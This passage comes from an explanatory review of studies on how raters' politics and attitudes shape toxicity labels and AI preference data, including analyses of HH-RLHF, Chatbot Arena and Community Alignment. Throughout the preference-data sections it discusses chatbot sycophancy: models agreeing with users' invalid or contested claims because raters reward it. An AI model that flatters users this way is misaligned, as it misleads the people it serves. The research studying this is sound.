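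Such an experiment mainly tests whether raters can tell truth from persuasion. A crowdworker who chose the answer endorsing a misconception may already have believed it, or may never have heard of the subject and found the answer convincing. The weaker performance on harder misconceptions therefore isn't evidence that people reward their own side.

The result limits how strong raters' preference for answers that agree with the user can be. In every pair, the endorsing answer sided with the user, so crowdworkers who strongly wanted to please the user should have chosen it even when they could see the error, but most chose the correction. A misconception, however, has a factual correction that a careful rater can prefer. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on values, so a rater who wants to side with the user may find no clear error in an answer that does so.

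Having five raters per pair helps only if most of them can recognise the truth. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correction, a majority of five will choose it about 68% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, as it might be for a misconception that most people share, the majority will choose it about 32% of the time, so adding raters makes the result less accurate.

None of these experiments both recorded the raters' own views and varied the user's, so they cannot show whether raters prefer answers that agree with their own views or answers that agree with the user's.

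### How Democrats and Republicans rate the same answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall recorded raters' politics in an experiment on whether AI answers seem politically slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without being told which models wrote them, and judged their partisan slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, about 18 per person.

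This format is closer to paid rating than a conversation is, because participants read short answers side by side and had not written most of the questions. It also largely removes user-agreement, since a plain policy question contains no opinion for the rater to side with. People from both parties judged the same models, so the researchers could look for an attitude effect.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues might suggest instead that people recognise slant only when it goes against them, in which case Democrats would have called left-leaning answers neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Participants rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted,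 though this ranking applies only to models available by spring 2025.

The studies may have reached different results because they gave people different tasks. Rathje and colleagues had people judge a chatbot that had just supported or challenged their views. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had people compare answers and say which way each one leaned, and a Democrat can recognise a Democratic argument without feeling criticised. If so, developers may get more agreement between Democratic and Republican raters by asking which side an answer favours than by asking whether it is biased.

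Some difference between the parties remained. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less left-leaning slant, especially Republicans. The larger drop among Republicans is consistent with raters' attitudes affecting how much slant they see, but its cause is uncertain. Republicans may be more sensitive to arguments against their own side, or they may have seen more slant in the original answers, which would have left more room for improvement.

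Raters who agree about an answer's slant may also still disagree in preference data about which answer is better. A Democrat might correctly say that an answer favours Democrats and still choose it because it seems more accurate. But the Polarization Research Lab notes that the neutral instructions increased reported satisfaction, which suggests that at least some users prefer less partisan answers when the answers aren't tailored to their own opinions.

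## Labelling studies that measure raters' attitudes: toxicity, sexism, fairness and political slant

In the slant experiment, Democrats and Republicans judged the same AI answers. Researchers who study toxic language also give many raters the same texts. They often measure raters' attitudes with a questionnaire, which gives more detail than party alone, and correlate the scores with the labels.

Because all raters label the same texts, a gap between groups can't come from one group having received nastier posts. The design can show that ratings differ with raters' attitudes, but not what causes the difference. Researchers can't randomly assign people's politics, and conservative raters may also differ from liberal ones in age, education or where they live.

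### Toxicity and seven attitude scales

Sap and colleagues ran two studies of this kind with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 641 raters judged 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, including one that asked why there is no white history month. Another five were in African American English and contained no swearing or hostility. The last five, which included a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but insulted no group.

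For each post, raters used a five-point scale to say how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the first two answers into one offensiveness score. Afterwards, raters stated their politics and answered questions on seven attitudes. For the attitude the researchers call "racist beliefs", raters said how far they agreed with the five statements of the Modern Racism Scale, such as that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

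The table shows how each characteristic correlated with offensiveness scores. A dash means that the researchers found no significant link.

| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
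| Altruism | 0.38 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

Conservative raters and raters with high scores for racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The disagreement was mostly about degree, because raters in general thought the posts quite offensive. White raters gave them an average offensiveness score of 3.59 out of 5, and Black raters gave them 3.85.

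The second study was closer to how researchers build a training set. It used 571 posts from existing collections and 173 raters. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. To save time, the researchers asked only one question per attitude. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but the coefficient was only −0.13. The raters' politics had no significant link with their ratings of these posts.

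### How much of the variation attitudes explain

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. In the first study, raters' politics account for about 14% of the variation in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts (0.374 squared is 0.14), and racist beliefs account for about 26%.

These shares are higher than they would be for single ratings, because Sap and colleagues averaged each rater's scores over the five posts of each kind. A single rating depends partly on chance, such as whether the rater misread a joke. Averaging cancels out much of this chance variation but keeps the effect of the rater's attitude, which shifts all five ratings in the same direction.

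How much averaging strengthens the correlation depends on how consistent raters are. If a single rating has a correlation of *r* with an attitude, and a rater's scores for any two posts have a correlation of *c*, then the average of *k* ratings has a correlation of *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)) with the attitude. If *c* is 0.3, averaging over five posts changes a correlation of −0.25 to about −0.38, which is close to the published figure for politics. Averaging alone therefore raises the share of variation associated with the attitude from about 6% to 14%, with no change in how partisan the raters are.

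A training set contains ratings of individual posts, so the lower figure describes it better. Posts in a real collection also range from harmless to vile, which accounts for much of the variation in labels.

Single ratings probably explain part of the drop between the two studies. The second study's one-question attitude measures were also less precise, and its posts were more varied. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since the second study reports regression coefficients rather than correlations. With only 173 raters, it could also have missed a modest effect of politics.

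Both samples leaned liberal, by 59% to 29% in the first study and 54% to 30% in the second. Few people in the first study scored high for racist beliefs, so the correlation for that scale depends heavily on a small part of the sample. To find more conservatives, the researchers gave their recruitment survey a title that encouraged them to take part and, in some rounds, emphasised free speech. This may have attracted conservatives with unusually strong views on free speech, which would exaggerate the gap.

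### What the racist-beliefs scale measures

In the first study, scores for racist beliefs correlated with conservatism at 0.70, so the two measures share about half their variation. Several statements on the scale are close to ordinary political claims, such as the claim that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. A high score could reflect hostility to Black people or a conservative opinion about how much discrimination remains.

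The published correlations allow an estimate of how racist beliefs and politics each relate to raters' offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts when the other is held constant. The correlation is about −0.38 for racist beliefs and almost zero, about −0.02, for politics. Conservatives who answered the racist-beliefs scale as liberals did therefore seem to have rated the posts much as liberals did.

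This suggests that attitudes about race matter here, rather than conservatism in general. It doesn't show that prejudice is the cause, because a five-statement scale may measure conservative opinion on race more precisely than a question about politics does.

The scale also overlaps with the rating task. One of the 15 posts said that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal because Italians once received similar treatment. A rater who thinks discrimination is no longer a problem already partly agrees with this post, so the scale and the rating measure nearly the same opinion. The correlation may therefore partly reflect raters finding a claim less offensive when they believe it.

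### When liberals are the more lenient raters

Conservative raters found vulgar posts more offensive. In the first study, the correlation between raters' conservatism and their offensiveness ratings for these posts was 0.17, so conservatism accounted for about 3% of the variation. Traditionalism predicted the ratings better. Age could account for some of the link with traditionalism, because older people may both value tradition more and dislike swearing more.

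The results for posts in African American English are less consistent. In the first study, raters' politics did not correlate significantly with how offensive they found these posts, and correlated only marginally (0.08) with how racist they found them. In the second, conservatives rated such posts as more offensive (coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21).

The difference may be due to the posts. The first study used dialect posts without vulgar words, but many in the second contained swearing or slurs. Conservative raters were especially likely to call posts racist if they contained a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves in a friendly way. Part of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to particular words. Sap and colleagues also suggest that some raters consider any mention of race racist. They had expected white raters to judge dialect posts more harshly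 than Black raters did, but neither study found this.

A higher threshold for calling things offensive therefore doesn't fully explain conservatives' ratings. In the second study, supporters of free offensive speech were also more likely to call dialect posts racist, which general tolerance would not predict. Compared with a mostly conservative workforce, a mostly liberal one would probably flag more anti-Black posts and fewer posts with swearing.

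In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024), Democrats were also more lenient than Republicans on two political comments. The comments came from the YouTube channels of American cable news networks. One accused Democrats of planning to count abortions as Covid deaths, and 66% of Democrats called it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans. The figures for a profane comment against abortion were 66% and 77%. A third comment called for Donald Trump and his "deranged" sons to be sent to Iran, and 83% of each party found it offensive.

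If raters mainly defended their own side, Democrats would have been harsher on the first comment and Republicans more lenient on the second. However, the researchers chose these comments from 2,338 as illustrations, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

### Sexism and two kinds of right-wing attitude

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, found that attitudes associated with the political right can affect labels in opposite directions. They had 43 British raters label 1,600 online texts from two existing collections for sexism or misogyny, with up to 23 raters for each text.

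The raters completed three short scales. The right-wing authoritarianism scale measures support for tradition and cultural conservatism. The social dominance orientation scale measures approval of hierarchies in which some groups have power over others. The hostile neosexism scale measures opposition to women's demands and to policies meant to improve women's position.

Raters with high authoritarianism scores were more likely than those with moderate scores to call a text sexist, while raters with high social dominance or neosexism scores were less likely to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarians tend to hold protective, traditional ideas about women and so object to insults against them, while the other two groups may agree with what the texts say. A single left-right question would mix these groups together, and their opposite effects could cancel out.

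The evidence is weak, though. The coefficient for high authoritarianism was 2.61. If it is in log-odds, the usual unit for a yes-or-no label, raters with high authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds of calling a text sexist, but the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 90 times. Raters with very high authoritarianism showed no significant effect, which would be surprising if authoritarianism were the cause.

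The raters also agreed little more than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of them may have been careless. Random clicking alone would not create a link between labels and attitudes, but people who rush through the labels may also rush through the questionnaire, and the same clicking habits could then affect both.

### Guessing which side wrote a post

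Raters also label texts as left-wing or right-wing, and researchers use these labels to study political discussion. In *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) showed 158 American raters pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or idea. The author of one post seemed to lean left and the other right, judging by the forums they used. Raters had to say which post was more likely to come from a particular side.

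The majorities of left-leaning and right-leaning raters gave different answers on 28% of the 630 pairs. They differed most often on well-known partisan subjects, such as the Republican Party (54% of pairs) and Joe Biden (39%).

The overall figure is less striking next to the other comparisons. People who used Reddit but not its political forums disagreed with people who did not use Reddit on 26% of pairs, and regular news readers disagreed with other raters on 23%. At most five people judged each pair, so a group's "majority" was often one or two people. Groups that small will often disagree by chance, and politics seems to have added only a little to that disagreement.

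Raters were less likely to attribute a post to their own side when it abused an opponent, a pattern that is harder to explain by chance. A right-leaning rater, for example, was less likely than a left-leaning one to think that a post calling Biden a paedophile came from the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that raters wanted their own group to look good. The raters may also have been honestly mistaken, since people may know more decent members of their own side than of the other. In either case, a classifier trained on one side's labels could associate abuse with the other side.

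Using a language model as the labeller would introduce its own tendencies. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared language models with expert reviewers at AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news. The study used 9,830 articles to estimate how much an article's tone towards a subject such as Donald Trump changed its label. Tone affected the labels of models without special training two to three times as much as it affected the experts' labels. Chatterjee did not measure the experts' politics, so the comparison can't show whether their labels were neutral.

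### How well a rater's group predicts their labels

If members of a party shared a standard of offensiveness, they would agree with each other much more than with everyone else. Pandita and colleagues tested this on the cable news comments and on a sample of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The table shows agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Raters | News comments: within group | News comments: with others | Social media: within group | Social media: with others |
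|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Democrats agreed with each other only slightly more than with other people, and Republicans agreed with each other slightly less. One Republican's ratings are therefore a poor guide to what another will call offensive.

Pandita and colleagues also asked raters to predict what members of other political groups would find offensive. If these predictions were accurate, a developer with few conservative raters could use liberals in their place. Democrats' predictions for Republicans had an agreement of only 0.13 with Republicans' own labels. Republicans' agreement with each other was almost as low, at 0.14, so there was little consistent opinion for even a perceptive Democrat to predict.

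Judgments of fairness show a similarly small party gap. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 raters whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair and keep the other. The comments were often toxic, and those in a pair differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as one religion or another. The study used 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed a lot.

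Republicans had 1.10 times the odds of Democrats of accepting unequal treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Independents differed more from Democrats, with 0.81 times the odds. If 30% of Democrats accepted unequal treatment in a given case, about 32% of Republicans and 26% of independents would. A simple left-to-right scale would instead place independents between the two parties. Education had a larger effect than party. Raters who had not finished high school had 0.56 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree.

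The researchers then trained classifiers on each party's labels and scored them on a measure where guessing gets 50%. On Republicans' labels, the Republican-trained classifier scored 58.9% and the Democrat-trained one scored 58.8%. On Democrats' labels, they scored 58.0% and 57.7%, respectively. Changing which party supplied the training labels therefore made almost no difference. But this test used raters' guesses about what the average American would say, which may differ less between the parties than raters' own opinions do.

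Jiang and colleagues tried to predict individual raters' labels by giving language models a description of each rater's demographics and attitudes. At best, a short description raised the score of one model, FLAN-T5, from 63.8 to 65.8 out of 100, a gain within the margin of error. The same kind of description lowered Llama 3's score from 50.3 to 43.4. Earlier studies they cite also repeatedly found that demographic characteristics do not predict what an individual rater will do.

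The group difference can still be harmful even if it predicts individuals' labels poorly. Knowing that someone is a man is a poor way to guess their exact height, but a hundred men will almost certainly be taller on average than a hundred women. Likewise, thousands of labels from a mostly liberal workforce will almost certainly differ on average from thousands from a mostly conservative one.

### Telling raters what counts as toxic

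Instructions to raters can be descriptive or prescriptive. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own opinion, such as how offensive a post seems to them. Under prescriptive instructions, they apply a given definition whether or not they agree with it.

Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for their opinions. They note that many creators of hate speech datasets instead gave raters detailed definitions, and that some chose raters for their liberal views. Both practices could make labels more uniform, so the correlations in the two toxicity studies may be larger than those in many real training sets.

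Giving raters a definition does not seem to remove the effect, however. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) gave all raters the same broad definition of toxic content and required them to label at least seven of eight practice examples correctly before starting. For the political comparison, three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning people judged each of 500 comments that Reddit moderators had removed. Right-leaning raters still judged the comments significantly less toxic.

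The definition in that study covered anything "hurtful, derogatory or obscene", which people can judge by their own standards. A more exact rule might have worked better, although raters in the sexism study hardly agreed with each other even when they had the relevant guidelines from the original collections. To measure the effect of instructions, researchers would need to give raters the same posts with one kind of instruction or the other, chosen at random, and compare the political gap under each.

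A rule that removed the gap between liberal and conservative raters would not make the labels neutral. If every rater followed a definition that treated certain dialect words as offensive, the two groups would produce the same labels, but those labels would reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the definition. Sap and colleagues point out that researchers have found bias against African American English in some of the datasets with detailed definitions.

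Some newer projects record raters' views but don't examine these links. For *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), two highly educated raters labelled Brazilian Instagram comments and completed a scale of social and economic conservatism. The paper leaves the effect of their characteristics on the labels to future work. With only two raters, the effect of politics couldn't be separated from the effects of other differences between them.

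### What a majority vote does to the gap

Developers often combine several labels by majority vote. Suppose each liberal rater has an 80% chance of flagging a certain post as toxic, each conservative rater has a 40% chance, and raters decide independently. The gap between an individual liberal rater and an individual conservative rater is 40 percentage points.

With three liberal raters, the post gets a toxic label if all three flag it (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. The same calculation for three conservatives gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the gap is now about 54 percentage points.

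| Panel of three | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|
| Three liberals | 89.6% |
| Two liberals, one conservative | 76.8% |
| One liberal, two conservatives | 54.4% |
| Three conservatives | 35.2% |

The vote widens the gap because it amplifies each group's existing leaning, and a larger panel widens it further. With nine raters, an all-liberal panel would flag the post about 98% of the time and an all-conservative panel about 27%.

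Majority voting can also narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. If each liberal had a 95% chance of flagging a post and each conservative an 80% chance, a panel of three liberals would flag it about 99% of the time and a panel of three conservatives about 90%, which reduces the gap from 15 points to about 10. A panel of three widens small differences when raters' chances of flagging a post are between about 21% and 79%, and narrows them outside that range. Raters' politics should therefore affect panels' labels most on borderline posts and least on posts that nearly everyone finds vile or harmless.

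A politically mixed pool of raters reduces the risk of slanted labels only if the panel for each post is also mixed. When a website assigns three raters at random from a pool that is half liberal and half conservative, about a quarter of posts will go to panels from only one side. Storing the individual votes, or the share of raters who flagged a post, avoids the exaggeration that majority voting causes. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers model the range of raters' judgments instead of a single majority label.

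### A commercial toxicity classifier

Sap and colleagues also checked whether a finished classifier resembled some raters more than others. They ran the 571 posts from their second study through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity-scoring system. They divided their raters by each attitude and calculated how closely each group's ratings followed the system's scores.

For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It was also one of 80 comparisons between groups, and a few of that many are likely to look notable by chance. When the researchers divided raters by politics, they found no significant difference for anti-Black posts or for posts in African American English.

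The higher correlation also doesn't mean that Perspective was as lenient as the raters with racist beliefs, because a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equally high. Raters low in racist beliefs may have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as highly racist. Their ratings would then vary little from post to post, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

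Sap and colleagues describe the case study as a pilot. They compared Perspective with their own raters, not with the people who labelled its training data, so even a clear match would not show that Perspective learned its standards from raters with those attitudes.

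## What existing preference datasets reward

The toxicity researchers could link labels to attitudes because they had surveyed their raters. Researchers who study preference data seldom can, because even rater identifiers are not reliably available, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

Much of the research therefore examines the answers instead of the raters, comparing the answers people chose with the ones they rejected to see whether the chosen ones agree more with the user. Sharma and colleagues made such a comparison and concluded that human preferences probably help to make chatbots sycophantic. Three years later, a team at Meta examined more comparisons, partly from the same dataset, and was more sceptical.

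### Four public datasets

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") is the public release of Anthropic's crowdworker data, described earlier. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read two answers and vote for one. For PRISM, researchers recruited people to hold conversations about values and other subjects and score the competing answers.

Meta built the fourth dataset, Community Alignment, to capture a wider range of preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how workers earning $28 to $90 an hour chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. The researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and at least 10 people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The workers wrote the other opening prompts and all later user messages.

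| Dataset | Raters | Author of the prompt | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | The rater | Two |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | The rater | Two, usually from different models |
| PRISM | 1,500 recruited participants | The rater | Up to four, from a pool of 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid workers in five countries | The researchers or the rater | Four |

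The first three datasets use author-coupled labelling, so self-agreement and user-agreement predict the same choices in them. Community Alignment mixes author-coupled and independent labelling.

### A regression on 23 features

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 answer 24 questions about each pair, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite, funnier or better written. GPT-4 could call a tie. Two questions were about agreement. One was which answer better fitted the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated, and the other was which better fitted those the user had implied. The researchers report these two as a single feature, which leaves 23 features.

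Each feature counts as +1 if GPT-4 picked the first answer, −1 if it picked the second and 0 for a tie. The regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a total, *s*. It then converts *s* into the probability that the rater chose the first answer, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). A total of zero gives 50%, and a higher total gives a higher probability. The regression is Bayesian, which means that the researchers started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be negative or positive, then used the data to revise that assumption.

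The regression, which used 23 simple features, correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of the 1,000 pairs kept aside for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on the same data, reached about 72%.

No single feature had much influence. Being ahead on one feature and tied on all the others raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% at most, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. But the weights add up, so an answer that was ahead on five features of that strength would have a total weight of 1.2 and a 77% chance of winning.

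Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. The researchers refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried removing individual features. Agreement stayed near the top, but in some versions an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data reward accuracy as well as agreement.

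The agreement feature is broad enough to include ordinary helpfulness. If a user says they dislike spicy food, a mild recipe fits their preferences better than a hot curry, and a rater who chooses it is rewarding a helpful answer. The regression holds truthfulness constant, which should remove some of the cases in which an answer agrees with the user because the user is right. But it relies on GPT-4's judgment of which answer is more truthful. When GPT-4 misses an error, the regression can count a rater's preference for accuracy as a preference for agreement.

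### Checking the user's claim first

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They also tested AI judges and stored user profiles as sources of sycophancy.

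An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first classified each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. For instance, the claim that turmeric cures arthritis is unsupported, while the claim that remote work is more productive is contested because experts disagree. The grader then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

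The main measure is the win–loss margin, which is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. If raters ignored agreement, and agreement was unrelated to anything else they liked, the margin would be zero. The researchers paired each chosen answer in Community Alignment with each of the three rejected ones.

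| Dataset | Margin | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Community Alignment's raters chose the most agreeable of the four answers only 5.3% of the time. This figure is less decisive than it may seem, because often no answer stands out as the most agreeable. If one did in about a fifth of cases, raters who picked at random would choose it in about 5% of all cases.

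### How far the two analyses conflict

Both analyses find a similarly modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the one dataset they share. The Meta figures imply that, excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. The regression by Sharma and colleagues estimates that raters prefer an agreeing answer at most about 56% of the time when the other features are equal. The Meta figure may be higher because it does not control for politeness, accuracy or any other feature.

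The disagreement is about how much of this preference is a fault. The next table shows the margins for different kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
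| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the margin was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Raters were therefore often rewarding warranted agreement, which the earlier regression could not have shown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had the grader flag answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In HH-RLHF, only the chosen answer had this fault in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 6.4%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 10.9% and 8.8%.

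Chatbot Arena's voters were more consistent about avoiding answers that made the opposite mistake and challenged a user who deserved agreement. Only the rejected answer made this mistake in 6.3% of pairs, and only the chosen answer made it in 2.2%. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unnecessary argument.

Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate study of social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. In four preference datasets, it appeared significantly more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the differences were small.

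However, small averages can hide strong preferences on particular subjects. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, which is hard to justify. Contested claims matter more for politics. A user who writes that a higher minimum wage would do more good than harm is making a contested claim, and a good answer would set out both sides. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters clearly favoured agreement with contested claims, by up to 19.6% for moral ones. But the moral category also includes quarrels with landlords and relatives, so these figures are not estimates for political prompts.

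The margins for single kinds of claim are also uncertain. The researchers included any kind with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, chance alone could move a margin by about 15 points in either direction. It could move Community Alignment's margins further, because each choice produces three pairs that are not independent. Community Alignment's −2.3% on invalid moral claims is therefore compatible with raters having no preference, or even mildly preferring agreement.

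Both teams used an AI system to grade the answers. The Meta grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, and in every mismatch it flagged inappropriate agreement where the humans did not. The researchers regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs with two other AI models. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that they were level, in only 54% to 61% of cases. Random errors of this kind would make the margins look smaller than they are. The overall pattern remained, with margins of 7.1% to 10.6% for HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% for Chatbot Arena and 1.5% to 3.4% for Community Alignment.

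### Why Community Alignment looks different

Part of the difference comes from ties. In nearly 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable, compared with about 40% in HH-RLHF. If Community Alignment's raters had favoured the more agreeable answer in the remaining pairs as strongly as HH-RLHF's did, the margin would have been about 5.3%. The observed margin was 1.5%, so they also seem to have cared less about agreement when one answer was more agreeable than the other.

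The datasets also differ in their mix of claims. About 92% of HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has more moral claims and far more claims about the user's own character. HH-RLHF has more valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid claims and more users who seem unwilling to hear criticism. The mix can affect the totals, since raters have good reason to choose agreement more often when more claims are valid. But it can't be the main reason for Community Alignment's low margin, because the margin is also low within each kind of claim. For valid factual claims, it is 4.1%, compared with more than 14% in the other two datasets.

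A third possibility is that the rater's role matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF crowdworkers as playing the part of a user. Community Alignment's workers sometimes judged answers to a prompt the researchers had written, so they had less pride at stake.

The results for users who resist criticism fit this explanation. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for valid claims was 21.8% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4% when the user seemed open to it. When an open user made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5%, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The voters are the users themselves, and people who ask for criticism may be more willing to reward it.

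As the potential harm rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with a serious problem want reassurance, while crowdworkers who invent one can judge the answer more calmly. The contrast could also arise because the two datasets contain different kinds of high-stakes prompts.

Instructions may matter as well. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers little guidance, whereas Community Alignment's workers received training and took attention tests. They also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. People who must justify a choice may notice that they like an answer only because it flatters them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's workers also judged more explicitly in terms of values.

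Language does not seem to explain the difference, since the English part of Community Alignment had a margin of just 0.7%. However, the American raters favoured agreement by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and by only 3.4 points on valid ones, the opposite of what careful raters would do. The 10.1-point figure comes from 375 pairs, or about 125 choices, so it may be partly chance. It is still a reason not to assume that Community Alignment's methods protect against undeserved agreement everywhere.

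No experiment has tested any of these explanations. The three datasets differ in prompts, people, pay, instructions and answers all at once. To test the effect of the rater's role, researchers could give one group prompts written by another and compare the two groups' choices between the same answers. It would also help if outside researchers repeated the analysis, since three people who wrote the Meta paper also helped create Community Alignment.

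### Answers that raters never saw

A rater's politics can affect preference data only if the answers being compared differ politically. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers often express very similar values. They measured values along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, which compares people's values across countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. Both correlate with common political divides.

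The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They had 21 models answer the prompts and used an AI judge to classify the values in the answers. In English, all the models leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expressive values. In sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, a traditional answer appeared only 15% of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time.

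Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. A religious rater might prefer an answer that mentions the comfort of faith. If all four answers are secular, the rater has to choose by something else, such as tone or length, and the choice doesn't show that preference. Adding more religious raters would not change this. A secular lean in the finished data could therefore come from the model that wrote the answers, even if the raters were balanced.

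The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, chose between two answers reflecting different values (such as traditional and secular), a balanced answer, and a default answer from Meta's Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's scores.

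Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Each person's score on a dimension averages only a handful of choices, so even people with identical tastes would get fairly different scores. The models' scores average over many more prompts, which by itself makes them cluster more tightly. But chance does not explain why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the narrow range of answers limits what a model can learn. They used the opening prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition. Models trained on the judge's choices hardly changed when the answers were sampled in the usual way. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the trained models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because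 the judge was completely consistent in its aims, unlike human raters, the failure with ordinary answers is more informative than the size of the success. Community Alignment uses the second method for three of the four opening answers.

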